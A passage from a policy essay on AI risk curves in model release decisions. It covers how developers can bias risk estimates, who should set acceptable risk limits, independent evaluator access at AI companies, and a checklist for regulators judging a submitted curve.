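If a release depends on a risk estimate, the developer has a reason to make the estimate low, and it could do so without lying. If a risk model multiplies six uncertain inputs and the developer sets each one 20% below its best guess, the estimate falls by almost three quarters (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), yet each choice would be easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues concede that fixing the limit in advance strengthens this temptation, because the company can still adjust the estimate when it can't change the limit.

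They suggest using more outside assessors with varied backgrounds and asking each about only one step of the pathway. Assessors who don't see the other steps can't easily steer the final result, though they may still guess which direction their client would prefer. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

Another possible remedy is for a regulator to supply the attempt rates and require every developer to use them. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have intelligence on the number, abilities and intentions of attackers. Attempt rates are the weakest input in Righetti's model, so this would fix the input where developers could most easily hide a low estimate. It would also make their curves more comparable.

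### Who has the authority to set the line

Even if regulators set the limit, as Koessler and colleagues would prefer, they would still have to make value judgments when using cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators, for example, looked at aviation to decide how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. The same method would fit AI poorly, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than it earns for the company behind it.

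National regulators also face the problem that a model released in one country can cause deaths in any other. If the US accepted a risk of one in 10,000 a year, it would be accepting it for people abroad who had no vote on the matter. An international limit would have more legitimacy, but countries might take years to agree on one.

The objection about authority applies even more strongly to current practice. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, usually without stating it. California's SB 53 does little to change this. Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared minimum. A developer with a lax framework can therefore comply.

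### Who could audit a curve

Independent evaluators gained better access to AI companies in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October the company gave six METR staff members access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

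This access would help with part of an audit. Embedded evaluators could check whether a model has a stated capability, whether its safeguards work and whether the developer left out unfavorable test results. They could also examine the company's unpublished near misses. But most of the numbers in a curve come from outside the company. Embedded evaluators could directly help with only one of the six inputs to Righetti's biological model, the chance of technical success. An audit of the rest would need epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and people who know how to question experts.

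Redactions are a bigger problem for a curve than for an ordinary report, because one hidden input can change the whole result. An auditor who can't publish an input should at least publish how far the curve would move if that input were at either end of its range. These audits also depend on agreements with the companies under review, so a regulator that relied on them would want a legal right of access.

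### A checklist for judging a submitted curve

A regulator, journalist or board member who receives a curve could ask these questions:

1. **What is one event?** The developer should define it, give the unit of severity and redraw the old curve if either has changed since the last submission.
2. **What is the comparison?** There should be one curve with AI and one without, from a named baseline, and the developer should state whether they cover one model or the whole world.
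3. **When does it expire?** The curve needs a date, an assumed level of capability and access, and a list of events that would require a new one.
4. **Which line is it?** The label should state whether it is a mean, a median or another percentile.
5. **Where does the evidence stop?** The graph should mark the severity beyond which its shape comes from a formula or a guess.
6. **Which input matters most?** The developer should show the result with that input at both ends of its range, and say who chose the value.
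7. **What is missing?** The answer should cover omitted pathways, shared causes, extinction and harms that don't involve deaths.
8. **Who set the limit, and when?** A limit that the developer chose after seeing the estimate should carry little weight.
9. **Can an outsider reproduce it?** An independent auditor should be able to rerun the calculation and ought to report the effect of any redaction.
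10. **What would the developer have done if the curve were ten times higher?** If the answer is "the same thing", the curve played no part in the decision.
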